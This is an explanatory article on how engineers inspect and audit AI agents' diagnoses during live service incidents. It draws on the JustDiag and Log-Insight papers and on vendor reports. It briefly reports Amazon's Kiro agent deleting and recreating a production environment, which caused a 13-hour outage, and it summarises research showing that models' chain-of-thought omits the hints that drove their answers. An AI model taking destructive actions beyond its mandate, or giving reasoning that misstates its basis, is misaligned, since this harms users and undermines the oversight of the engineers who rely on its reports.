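# Inspecting and auditing what AI agents find during live operational incidents

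## How incidents are investigated and what AI agents now do in them

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a live service that people must respond to while it is happening. For example, a shop's checkout might stop taking cards, or a hospital's booking system might become very slow. Companies that run such services keep engineers on call, and AI agents now work beside them. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in several steps to reach a goal. During an incident, it can search the failing system's records, propose a cause and recommend a repair. Some agents also carry out the repair. The engineer then has a few minutes to decide whether to trust the agent's diagnosis. Inspecting the diagnosis means checking it during the incident. Auditing means reconstructing afterwards what people and agents saw, concluded, approved and did, and the auditor may not have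 been there.

### From the page to the written review

Most incidents begin with an alert, a rule that fires when a measurement crosses a limit. The alert pages the responder, usually the engineer whose turn it is to be on call. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk about his work as a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, Palcuie describes a bad night on call, with a page at 3 a.m., another at 4:30 because a different database has broken, and a team meeting at 9. His own team can hand the duty from London to the American West Coast at six in the evening, but a team of four in one city can't.

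The responder starts with telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself, mostly as logs, metrics and traces. A log is a series of timestamped lines, each recording an event such as a refused payment. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as failed requests per minute or memory in use. A trace records one request's path through all the services that handled it, using an identifier that each service passes to the next. Triage is a quick first reading of this data to judge how serious the failure is, whom it affects and who else to call in. Responding to a large failure requires a chain of command, and Google based its own on the Incident Command System, a US standard for emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. For familiar alerts, the team often has a runbook (Google calls it a playbook), which contains written instructions with the graphs to look at and the commands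 to try.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering (SRE, the work of keeping services running), tells responders to make the system work as well as it can before looking for the cause of the failure. For instance, they might divert traffic from a broken cluster of servers to a healthy one, because users gain nothing if the service goes down while engineers are looking for the cause.

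Remediation is any change to a live system meant to end or reduce an incident. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) walks through a simulated outage, and Google Cloud's text of the article lists the standard options: drain traffic, roll back to the previous version, restart, or add capacity. None of these requires a full explanation of the failure, but choosing among them requires at least a guess. A rollback fixes a bad release but not a full disk, so responders can rarely put off root cause analysis, the search for what caused the incident, until the incident is over. Remediation can also destroy evidence. A restart, for example, clears a server's memory. In its chapter, Google asks responders to preserve evidence such as logs even while they hurry.

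Companies' incident metrics reflect this difference. Mean time to mitigation is the average time until users are no longer affected. Mean time to repair, or to resolution, is usually the average time until the team considers the problem closed. Teams define "closed" differently, so a vendor's advertised reduction can be hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

Once users are safe, the team looks for the underlying fault, fixes it and writes a review, usually called a postmortem. Google's *Incident Management Guide* calls for an honest and timely one, with corrective actions that the team must complete. Palcuie distrusts reviews that name a single root cause. A faulty rollout may set off the failure, but other things had to be wrong too, such as a fallback database that nobody had tested. He finds Claude, Anthropic's model, useful for the tedious parts of a postmortem but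 "very jumpy" about causes, and he asks colleagues not to circulate its drafts until a person has reviewed them.

### How an agent investigates

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in network and IT operations. It calls a system agentic if it keeps track of its state between steps, picks its own tools and carries out multi-step plans, with or without a person approving some of the steps. In practice, such a system works in a loop. The model receives the alert text and a description of each available tool, then writes a tool call, such as a query for the last hour of server errors. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. Based on that result, the model either writes another call or stops and reports.

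Palcuie gives an example from New Year's Eve 2025, when one of Anthropic's models was returning server errors and he asked Claude to investigate. Claude's first query found an unhandled exception in the image-processing code. Claude searched the code and found that the faulty path had been live for weeks without trouble. It then pulled some of the failing requests and found that each carried exactly 22 images. Another query traced them to about 200 accounts, all of which had started sending such requests that night. A further query found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same window from the same email template, about 3,800 of which had not sent anything yet. In its report, Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Palcuie says that on his own he would have filed a bug with the team that owns the code and never called the people who handle account abuse.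 A fixed script probably could not have connected the image bug to the dormant accounts, since nobody would have known in advance to write the later queries.

Palcuie is much less happy with how Claude interprets graphs. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results to avoid reprocessing a whole conversation for every new piece of text. If the cache fails, the servers have to redo that work, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Palcuie says Claude reads this as a surge in demand every time and recommends more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. He says a note in its standing instructions fixes this one pattern, but Claude remains just as likely to confuse correlation with cause in the next ninety-nine. This is one engineer's experience with the models of early 2026, and he grants that people make the same mistake, but he adds that Claude's explanation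 would immediately persuade a newcomer to the team.

### Tools, the Model Context Protocol, and read and write access

An agent can only inspect systems that someone has connected it to. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect them. For example, a team can put a small program called an MCP server in front of its log store. The server lists the available operations, with a description and the required inputs for each. Any agent that uses the protocol can then call those operations without custom code for that log store. In the conference talk *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG, and the MCP*, Amazon engineer Papapanagiotou (2025) described using MCP to bring logs, configurations and tickets into a model's prompt during incidents.

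MCP standardises the call. What the call can change depends on the tools behind the server and on the permissions they run with. Read access lets an agent query logs or fetch a configuration file. Write access lets it alter something, such as the number of running servers or the version of the software on them. Bilal and colleagues use the split to define how much autonomy a system has. They picture a ladder on which each rung $k$ is a triple,

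$$\mathcal{A}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}},\ \mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}},\ \mathcal{G}_k),$$

where the first term is the set of read-only tools, the second the set of tools that can change things, and the third the set of gates. A gate is a condition, enforced outside the agent, that a remediation must meet before it runs. On the bottom rung the agent only retrieves and summarises. On the top one it makes changes and checks the results continuously. In between they separate drafting a change from applying it, so an agent may write out a rollback in full and still have no means of running it.

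Most of the work of investigation is reading. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of tool calls in Amazon's Kiro triage system are reads. With the few remaining calls, an agent can turn a bad diagnosis into a second outage. *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* (Jacobs) reports that in December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro, the company's AI coding assistant, make changes without human intervention. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro deleted and recreated the environment of a system that shows customers their costs, and the interruption lasted 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Amazon blamed access control and said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. That is a fair description of the fault, and access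 control matters even more for agents than for people because an agent can use such permissions in seconds.

### What agents do in production at the end of 2026

Ordinary commercial products now start diagnosing an incident when the alert fires, before anyone asks them to. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how this works in AWS's DevOps Agent. An alarm fires, and a notification service triggers a short program that signs the alarm's details and sends them to the agent. The agent reads firewall logs, routing tables and recent configuration changes, names a likely cause and presents a repair plan for review. AWS has since broadened the product and renamed it Ops Agent. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that AWS announced its general availability in December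 2026. According to AWS, customers can define which actions the agent may take and approve them before they run.

The performance figures come almost entirely from companies that sell the agents. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) relayed figures from the product's trial period of up to 75% less time to repair and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. AWS also quotes a customer it selected, Western Governors University, that resolved a disruption in 28 minutes, compared with an estimated two hours without the agent.

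Engineers who run services tend to be more cautious. Krafton, the publisher of the game PUBG, gives agents access to its incident data through an MCP server, for debugging and for drafting reviews and handover notes. Its engineer Junghun Kim told a conference in June 2026 that the agents only assist, because a wrong action that is hard to undo would do too much harm, as TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports. Krafton's mean time to repair had fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, but Kim credited the response process that the company had spent nine years building, "not some sort of AI magic." At Anthropic, Palcuie said in March that Claude had not taken over the on-call rotation. The company does use Claude as the first responder for failures in the pipeline that builds, tests and deploys its code, as Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes. Claude starts each of those investigations by reading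 a running log of earlier incidents.

Some agents act alone. Google's reliability engineers have built agents that investigate incidents and sometimes mitigate them autonomously. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* explains that the company labels past incidents with risk categories, which agents consult before applying a mitigation. A longer Google paper, also titled *AI in SRE*, describes one system, AI Operator, that does the reasoning and another, Actus, that carries out the actions. Komodor sells an agent for infrastructure teams, and its co-founder says in TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* that the agent can resolve about 30% of cases by itself and just inform a human.

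Vendors claim more for their newest products. Honeycomb (2026) announced agents in November that act within limits a team sets. In December, NeuBird launched an agent that acts as incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgment, according to *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), an interview with NeuBird's president. ResolveAI sells an agent that responds to the page first and escalates to an engineer only if it has to. ResolveAI's press release, *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model* in Business News This Week, reports that a single investigation by its specially trained model passed 38.8% of the time on 49 difficult production cases, so one diagnosis of a hard failure from that model is more likely to be wrong than right. ResolveAI also says that its complete product solved about twice as many incidents as general coding agents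 on a separate set of 178 alerts.

Bilal and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to August 2026, also found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or execute repairs. Companies are selling agents that make these changes and repairs despite the less complete evidence.

### A constructed incident

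The following case is invented. At 14:02 a new release reaches 20% of a payment service's servers, the first stage of a gradual rollout. At 14:03 a scheduled batch job starts processing a large set of records in one run. At 14:05 the share of failed payments rises from 0.2% to about 9%, and the responder gets an alert on their phone.

There are two hypotheses, or possible causes. The first is that the new release contains a fault that makes payments fail on the servers running it. The second is that the batch job used up the limited number of connections the database can have open at once, so payment servers wait for a connection until their requests expire. Both the release and the batch job came shortly before the failures, and the overall failure rate of 9% is consistent with either. If every server handles an equal share of payments, a fault confined to the new release would have to stop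 about 44% of payments on its 20% of servers to produce that rate. A connection shortage could produce it by stopping one payment in eleven across all servers.

The agent has read the telemetry and recommends rolling back the release. This is reasonable, as Palcuie advises trying a rollback where rollbacks are easy and seeing whether the errors fall. But if the database is short of connections, the old version will fail as the new one did, and several minutes of payments will be lost before the responder finds that out. What is the recommendation based on, and what else could explain the failures? Is the rollback allowed to run, who has to agree to it, and who is responsible if it is the wrong repair?

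## What a finding must contain to be inspectable

The agent's recommendation to roll back the release in the payment incident depends on a finding. That finding is inspectable if the responder can retrieve and check three things without the agent's help: the observations used as evidence, each with its source, its time range and the query that produced it; the other explanations the agent considered, with any evidence for or against each; and the checks that failed or that nobody has run yet.

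The responder has to be able to check a finding without relying on the model, because a model that has misread a graph can keep citing the same graph to support its reading. If the finding includes a query that splits failed payments by software version, the responder can run it in the log store and compare the failure rates. The finding may still be false, but the responder will catch the mistake much sooner.

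### Explanations, chains of thought and log dumps

Suppose the agent writes: "The 14:02 release introduced a fault in the payment path. Failures began three minutes later, so a rollback should restore service." This explanation is fluent and may be correct, but a responder can check only the timing, which fits the batch job equally well. Claude's explanation of Palcuie's broken cache had a similar weakness, since nothing in it pointed to the observation that would have refuted it.

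Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some products display it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this text often misdescribes what produced the answer, even though it looks like a record of the investigation. In one experiment they review, Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 began to favour that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the position and justified whichever option they had picked. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues included an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. All of these models are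 old by now, and newer ones may do better or worse.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes a milder view of such results. A short explanation can't list every influence on an answer, so a chain that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. Barez and colleagues also don't require a chain to report every internal computation, and they recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring. For example, if a chain shows that the agent took a doubling of requests for a surge in demand, a responder can check that interpretation.

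For incident work, though, I<br>

would not make much depend on this dispute. Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought describes the model, and the responder needs to know about the database. A faithful chain can report accurately how the model misread a graph, and an unfaithful one can accompany a query result that settles the matter.

A raw log dump has the opposite fault, since it may hold all the evidence but contains no finding. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single 30-minute incident window at Huawei can produce more than two million log lines. Reading them at one line a second would take 23 days. A transcript of the agent's tool calls is shorter and preserves the queries, but the responder still has to work out which queries are relevant to the conclusion.

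### The five objects in JustDiag

*JustDiag!*, a June 2026 paper by Bi, Jiang and colleagues, mostly at Peking University, describes a diagnosis system that exports a structured record along with its report. A coordinating model proposes hypotheses and sends questions to several "experts", agents that each examine one area, such as storage or the network. Together they fill in the record's five kinds of object. The examples below come from the payment incident.

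| Object | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence item | Identifier, source, span within the source, description | Payment logs, 14:05 to 14:08: 9.1% of payments failed on new-release servers and 8.9% on old ones |
| Finding | Identifier, supporting evidence items, the expert that produced it, confidence from 0 to 1, content | The failure rate does not depend on the software version |
| Hypothesis | Identifier, context in which it arose, content, status | A fault in the new release makes payments fail on the servers running it |
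| Claim | Identifier, parent hypothesis, priority, content | Failures concentrate on the new-release servers |
| Assessment | Claim, verdict, confidence, priority, rationale | Contradicts: the two failure rates are almost equal |

Separating evidence from findings lets a responder accept the two percentages and still reject the agent's conclusion from them. Claims make hypotheses testable. "The release is faulty" is too broad to look up, but a responder can check the logs to see whether "failures concentrate on the new-release servers". If they do, that is evidence that the release is faulty. An expert judges a claim as "supports", "contradicts" or "insufficient".

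JustDiag's evidence item has a source field that names the telemetry or tool output and a span that marks the relevant part, but no field for the query. The source and span may be enough for the recorded metrics Bi and colleagues tested the system on. In a live incident, the responder also needs the query, because a different filter on the same logs can give a different percentage.

The system then links these objects in a graph. Evidence supports findings, and findings support or contradict hypotheses:

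$$e \xrightarrow{\ \text{supports}\ } f \xrightarrow{\ \text{supports or contradicts}\ } h$$

Other links show that one hypothesis is an alternative to another, or that the system selected it over a rival. Claims and assessments accompany the graph, along with a list of unresolved matters: conflicts, missing evidence that would distinguish between the hypotheses, remaining uncertainties and recommended next checks. Bi and colleagues first tried treating diagnosis as completing a proof. They abandoned this approach because production failures rarely show one clear chain from observation to cause, and a system that must complete a proof may close a case too early.

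The average graph in the trial had about 61 nodes and 68 links, too many to read during an outage, so the exported record also lists the leading hypothesis, the alternatives not yet ruled out, the main findings and conflicts, and what to check next. A responder would start with this list and open the underlying evidence only where something looks doubtful.

### Scoring the payment incident

JustDiag ranks hypotheses by adding up the assessments of their claims. If $\mathcal{C}(h)$ is the set of claims attached to hypothesis $h$, then

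$$\text{Score}(h)=\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}(h)}\big(\text{Sup}(c,h)-\text{Con}(c,h)\big),$$

where Sup is the total of supporting assessments of a claim and Con the total of contradicting ones. Insufficient assessments stay in the record but don't change the score. Suppose the agent attaches two claims to each hypothesis in the payment incident, each claim gets one assessment, and every assessment has a weight of 1.

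| Hypothesis | Claim | Result | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release fault | Failures began soon after the release | Release at 14:02, failures at 14:05 | Supports | +1 |
| Release fault | Failures concentrate on new-release servers | 9.1% on new, 8.9% on old | Contradicts | −1 |
| Connection shortage | The database has no free connections | 500 of 500 in use | Supports | +1 |
| Connection shortage | The batch job holds most of the connections | Query timed out | Insufficient | 0 |

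The release hypothesis scores 0 and the connection hypothesis scores +1. The case for the agent's recommended rollback now looks weak, since only the timing supports it.

JustDiag also calculates claim coverage, the fraction of a hypothesis's claims that have at least one assessment:

$$\text{Cov}(h)=\frac{\text{claims under } h \text{ with at least one assessment}}{\text{all claims under } h}.$$

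Both hypotheses have a coverage of 2/2, or 1. The claim about the batch job counts as covered because "insufficient" is also an assessment. Full coverage means that an expert looked at every claim, though some claims may still have no answer.

The system then assigns the case one of four end states. A case is "resolved" when the leading hypothesis has strong support, adequate coverage, negligible conflicts and no missing evidence that could separate it from its rivals. "Provisionally resolved" means that one explanation is clearly ahead but minor ambiguity remains. "Need more evidence" means that the evidence doesn't yet justify closing the case but useful checks remain. A case is "stalled" when the system can't responsibly close it and further checks seem unlikely to help.

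The payment incident is in the state "need more evidence", because the responder can still find out which programs hold the 500 connections, and the answer could change the repair. The new release might be opening database connections and never returning them, a third explanation that fits everything the agent has seen so far. All the servers share the same 500 connections, so the old version would fail about as often as the new one. In that case, a rollback could be the right repair after all. If the batch job holds the connections, the responder should pause the job.

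Bi and colleagues intend the score only for ranking hypotheses, so a score of +1 is not a probability that the hypothesis is true. The score also depends on which claims the agent happened to write. The batch job started at 14:03, so the agent could have added a timing claim to the connection hypothesis. That would have raised the score to +2 without anyone learning anything new.

Repetition also inflates the score. In the working system, each assessment adds its confidence, from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1.5 for a high-priority claim, 1 for a medium one or 0.75 for a low one. In one incident, Case 7 in the paper, a single claim contributed 23.85 points. At a maximum of 1.5 points each, that takes at least sixteen supporting assessments, which are not independent evidence if they read the same metrics. Case 7 stalled even though its leading hypothesis reached 67.27, while the system resolved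 another case at 18.73.

### When an empty result counts as evidence

The agent was right to mark the claim about the batch job "insufficient" when its query timed out. This is easy to get wrong because a failed query can look exactly like one that found nothing. AWS's sample Python code for its CloudWatch log service waits until a query's status is complete, failed, cancelled, timed out or unknown, then returns the list of results in every case. An agent that receives only an empty list can't tell whether the query completed.

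Partial results are just as much of a problem. AWS warns that a query still in progress returns only some of its results. Elasticsearch, which many companies use to search logs, returns partial results by default when parts of an index fail or time out.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's diagnosis agent, counts an empty result against a hypothesis only if the query's target, time range, permissions and status were all valid. If the query about the batch job had come back empty, the responder would want to know four things before counting that against the connection hypothesis: that the agent queried the live payment database, that the query covered the minutes when payments were failing, that the agent's account had permission to see other programs' connections, and that the query finished. A refused or timed-out query belongs in the record as a failed check,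 but it is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes that ordinary software label each required piece of evidence as resolved, an empty match, a lookup error or stale. If a required item isn't resolved, the agent must name what is missing and either withhold its conclusion or pass the decision to a person. Song offers this as a design method and doesn't test it in a controlled experiment. The proposal adds a useful point to Meta's rule: an empty match proves nothing unless the source covers the question. For example, many companies keep traces for only a sample of requests, so a valid search can come back empty even though the failure happened.

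Language models often miss this. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about items that didn't appear in a provided text. The right answer was "no" if the text was a complete list covering the question, and "unknown" if it was partial or covered something narrower. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37% of the "unknown" cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%.

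Stating the rule in the prompt helped all three models, but none became reliable. They had the most trouble with text that was only implicitly partial, such as a page of top search results. Telling Qwen to prefer "unknown" when in doubt cut its false "no" answers from 27% to 13%, but it then withheld a justified "no" 31% of the time, up from 13%. These were small models working on student records, drug labels and similar texts, so the rates won't carry over directly to incident agents. The errors are still a good reason to have software attach the query's status and coverage to each result rather than leave the model to infer them.

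### The trial on 66 incidents

Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre. Gemini 3 Flash did the diagnosis and GPT-5.4 graded it. They mainly compared JustDiag with a control that had the same basic architecture but lacked the machinery for justifying a diagnosis, and also with two existing diagnosis agents, RCAgent and Flow-of-Action.

| System | Outcome score | Process score | Completed cases | Average time | Average tokens |
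|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustDiag | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62 of 66 | 457 s | 218,000 |
| Matched control | 51.0 | 44.0 | 65 of 66 | 316 s | 154,000 |
| RCAgent | 44.3 | 9.5 | n/a | 64 s | 22,000 |
| Flow-of-Action | 42.8 | 9.3 | n/a | 276 s | 93,000 |

The outcome score measures the quality of the final diagnosis. The process score is the average of five grades for the record: how well it ties findings to evidence, handles alternatives, handles contradictions, lets a reader trace the reasoning and shows uncertainty. JustDiag gained between six and seven points on both scores. But it used about 42% more tokens and took nearly two and a half minutes longer, which is a long delay when payments are failing.

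Scores varied widely between incidents, and the outcome score had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If we treat the two sets of runs as separate samples, the outcome gain is a little under two standard errors and the process gain is a little under three. Both systems worked on the same incidents, so comparing them incident by incident could give a firmer result.

Correctness also makes up only 40% of the outcome score, and the rest covers evidence, causal coherence and usefulness. The judge compares each diagnosis with a "silver" reference, an account written by the site's engineers that may be wrong or incomplete. It also receives the alternatives and conflicts that the system kept, and its instructions allow partial credit for a diagnosis that differs from the reference but preserves relevant alternatives. Some of JustDiag's gain could therefore come from showing the judge its alternatives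 rather than from better diagnoses.

The process scores of RCAgent and Flow-of-Action mean very little because neither system exports the kind of record that the judge grades, which made scores near 9 almost inevitable. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that a system with such a score may still be able to produce a plausible diagnosis. The matched control is a much fairer comparison. These numbers also shouldn't be compared with results from other papers. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026), a study of failures in a widely used system for running software across many servers, rejects comparisons between scores from different judge models as evidence of diagnostic ability.

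JustDiag resolved 61 of the 66 cases, provisionally resolved one and stalled on three. The end state of the remaining case was not published. Bi and colleagues interpret the drop from 65 completed cases to 62 as calibrated caution, and case 7 supports that interpretation. In the engineers' reference diagnosis, a sudden flood of connections overwhelmed a host and caused storage trouble as a side effect. The control confidently identified the disk as the cause. JustDiag favoured a flood of connections, kept the storage explanation as an alternative and stalled because a check needed to distinguish the two was missing.

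By contrast, JustDiag marked another published example, Case 6_2, as resolved, with full coverage and no key conflicts, even though its diagnosis differed from the reference. It attributed the incident to heavy writing to disk, while the reference cause is a burst of network traffic. The two challengers JustDiag recorded were a processor problem and a memory-swapping problem, so the reference cause was not among the alternatives. A responder could have noticed this omission in the record, but the end state did not indicate it. Three stalled cases are far too few to show that the system stops when it should.

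Bi and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time on ten incidents. The full system scored 53.6 for outcome and 53.8 for process. Without links from findings to evidence, the process score fell to 35.4 and the outcome score to 49.1. The process score was bound to fall somewhat, because the judge grades those links directly. The smaller drop in the outcome score suggests that an agent can write a diagnosis of nearly the same quality and leave the responder almost nothing to check. Even the full system had a link ratio of 0.80, which suggests that roughly one finding in five had no evidence attached.

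Removing the claim assessments lowered the outcome score to 45.9 and the process score to 45.6. Removing competition between hypotheses raised the outcome score slightly, to 55.8, and lowered the process score to 50.4. Dropping the coverage requirement had a similar effect, with scores of 54.1 and 50.1. Differences of a point or two on ten incidents are noise, so the trial provides little evidence that forcing the system to consider rival hypotheses makes its answer more accurate. The reason to list them is to let the responder see them.

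But increasing the number of hypotheses per incident from two to four raised the system's average time from about seven and a half minutes to more than twenty and lowered its outcome score from 63.6 to 53.2, although its process score rose from 53.1 to 60.0. During an outage, two or three serious hypotheses and a check that can decide between them are probably more useful than a longer list.

### Log-Insight and the numbers behind a hint

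Huawei's Log-Insight gives the responder much less than JustDiag does, but they can check it very quickly. Ordinary software samples the logs, groups similar lines and sorts them into errors and successes. It then looks for values that are unusually common among the errors, such as one server address or one version of an app. For a value $v$, it prints a hint when

$$P(v\mid \text{error})>0.01 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(v\mid \text{error})}{P(v\mid \text{success})+\varepsilon}>3,$$

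where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In other words, the value must appear in more than 1% of error logs and be over three times as common there as in success logs. A language model receives these hints and writes a ranked list of possible causes.

Each report has a section called Forensic Evidence that reproduces the numbers without passing them through the model. In one incident, a particular server address appeared in 15.3% of error logs and 0.0% of success logs. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues say an engineer can check such a figure against the log database in under 30 seconds. They also say Huawei's operators consistently named this transparency as their main reason for adopting the tool, but give no survey figures.

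The same calculation applies to the payment incident, where the new release runs on 20% of the servers. Payments fail at a rate of 9.1% on those servers and 8.9% on the rest, so the servers with the new release account for about 20.4% of failed payments and 20.0% of successful ones. The ratio is 1.02, so Log-Insight would print no hint about the release. If the fault were confined to the new release, its servers would account for about 98% of failures and 12% of successes, and the hint would be obvious. The responder still has to treat a missing hint as an empty result, because it is evidence that the release isn't the cause only if the logs record the software version and the tool examined that field.

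In tests on 11 past incidents, with ten runs each, Log-Insight placed the correct cause among its top three in over 90% of runs and took 27 seconds on average. A model graded these results too, but a human expert who rescored a fifth of them agreed more than 90% of the time. In some of the poorer runs, the software had isolated the right signal, but the language model ranked a more interesting explanation above it. A responder who looked only at the top of the list would have investigated the wrong cause, although the evidence section still contained the right numbers.

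Log-Insight's hints show what errors have in common, which may not be the cause. They don't record which explanations the evidence contradicts or which queries failed. The tool is also weaker when a failure affects everything evenly, such as a shortage of database connections. In the payment incident, it could quickly give the responder reason to doubt the rollback, but the responder would still have to find out what was holding the 500 connections.

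## Tools and workspaces shared by engineers and agents

In the payment incident, the agent's query about the 500 database connections timed out, so the responder has to run it again. They can do this quickly if they can paste the query into a tool they already use. If the agent reached the database through an interface that only agents can call, the responder has to write a new query and work out whether it measures the same thing, which takes much longer.

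A shared interface is a set of tools and a workspace that people and agents both use during an incident. It has three properties, and a product can have any one of them without the others:

- **Same queries:** a responder can run the exact call that the agent ran, with the same inputs and on the same data.
- **Same view:** the person and the agent read the same result, over the same time range and at the same level of detail.
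- **Same place:** people and agents post their findings in one record, where anyone working on the incident can dispute them.

### What goes wrong without each property

When an agent and a responder use different queries, two correct numbers can seem to contradict each other. Suppose the payment service retries each failed attempt once, and 30% of attempts fail independently of each other. The customer's payment fails only if both attempts do, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The agent's tool returns 9% because it counts failed payments, while the responder's query returns 30% because it counts failed attempts. The responder may then spend several minutes looking for a second fault that doesn't exist.

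Some vendors sell products that give agents a better view of the data than engineers get. In June, New Relic (2026), which makes monitoring software, announced Ground Truth, a product that gives agents insights "difficult to get through public APIs or basic query tools." Engineers can get these insights by asking an agent such as Claude Code, but they may have only the basic tools if they want to check the insights without an agent.

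A shared view matters even when an engineer and an agent have the same graph, because they may read it differently. In an example from one of Papapanagiotou's slides, the engineer sees traffic drop for 10 minutes after a deployment, while the agent, which reads the graph as an image, reports 12 minutes. In the payment incident, a two-minute error could move the start of the failures from 14:05 to 14:03, the minute the batch job began, and make the release look like the only change before the failures. Five-minute averages would cause a similar problem, because the release and the start of the batch job would fall in the same interval.

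Suppose a database engineer has already written in the incident channel that the batch job never opens more than 50 connections. The agent blames the batch job in a private panel on the responder's screen, so the engineer, the only person who could have corrected the finding, never sees it. The responder pauses the job, and nothing improves.

A team describes how it avoids this in an April article from CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure software. Its engineers had been spending 15 to 20 minutes on a first look at each alert. They set up HolmesGPT, an open-source agent, to do that work and post the result in the alert's Slack thread. Some parts of the team's system have central logs and traces, while others have only basic metrics and a command-line tool. The team writes down these differences for the agent, which should make it less likely to treat an empty search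 as evidence when there was nothing to search.

### The same handles for people and agents

Papapanagiotou presented a design for the same queries in October 2025 at SREcon25 EMEA, a conference for reliability engineers. He argued that responders lose time navigating between fragmented tools when they should be reasoning about the failure. His answer was "same tools, same handles", where a handle is a function that people and agents call by the same name. His slides list seven:

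| Function | What a responder might use it for |
|---|---|
| `logs()` | Find the error messages from failed payments |
| `metrics()` | See when the failure rate rose |
| `deployments()` | Find the 14:02 release |
| `tickets()` | Look for earlier incidents like this one |
| `ownership()` | Find out whom to call about the batch job |
| `topology()` | See which services depend on the database |
| `runbook()` | Get the team's instructions for the alert |

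MCP adapters supply the documentation and handle authentication for each function. If the agent reports that a release went out at 14:02, the responder can call `deployments()` and see the same entry.

The engineer and the agent make these calls under separate identities. In AWS, a role is an identity with its own permissions. The engineer's calls use a role tied to their login session, and the agent's calls use one tied to the program that runs it. The team can then see in the access log which of them made a call, and can give the agent narrower permissions. Google's reliability engineers similarly require agents to have their own identities and forbid them from using their developers' standing credentials.

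A drawback of separate identities is that identical calls can return different results. If the engineer's role can list every program's database connections and the agent's role can list only its own, the agent may report that almost nothing is connected. A responder who repeats the call will get a different result and won't know why unless the record includes the role used for the original call.

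Papapanagiotou also expects the agent to cite sources for any claim it makes. Under the heading "What we need", he lists this among the agent's performance targets, along with a first hypothesis in under 30 seconds and a helpful answer at least 70% of the time. The agent has read-only access by default.

An engineer and an agent who use the same functions can also miss the same information. None of the seven functions shows the schedule of batch jobs. If the 14:03 job doesn't appear in the logs or tickets they search, both could conclude that the release was the only recent change, and their agreement would make the rollback look much safer than it is.

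### Kiro's triage system

Amazon's Kiro team has built a system close to this design for its own service, which sends users' chat requests to models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Somarouthu, a developer on the team, described the system on Kiro's website in August 2026. He was writing about a product Amazon sells, and he chose which investigations to describe.

When an alarm fires, the monitoring software opens a ticket. A dispatcher program watches the ticket queues and starts a separate agent session for each ticket. The session can read the team's AWS accounts but not change them, and it has tools for logs, tickets, deployment pipelines, code review and Slack. It begins with an index of 107 playbooks, which the team calls skills, and opens the one that matches the ticket. According to Somarouthu, putting every playbook in the prompt stops working once there are about ten.

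The agent posts its diagnosis on the ticket, where engineers can read it and follow a link from each claim to the query that produced it. The system logs every step. The posts to the ticket are presumably among the 3.1% of tool calls that aren't reads.

In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, saying that customers were affected and that the cause was either a production bug or capacity scaling. Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but its diagnosis left two quite different causes open. The on-call engineer still had to decide whether to escalate the problem or fix the bug.

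Whether 13 minutes is fast depends on what the responder can do in the meantime. Google typically gives AI Alert, its read-only system for adding context to alerts, about two minutes because any delay in mitigation is harmful. AI Alert gathers recent changes, related anomalies and similar incidents, and links each finding to its source data. In the payment incident, a responder would want a partial report like this early, because payments would keep failing during a 13-minute wait.

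Another investigation shows why the links matter. An alarm on a new model looked like a capacity shortage across the whole model. The agent used request identifiers to match each error to a record of where the system had sent the request. It found that 96.5% of the errors came from two serving cells, which are isolated groups of servers. Somarouthu adds that the other cells had none, which leaves 3.5% of the errors unexplained. These may have come from requests with no matching record, and an engineer could check quickly with the linked query. The agent then checked whether the cells had uneven quotas and exposed a bug in a service that Kiro depends on.

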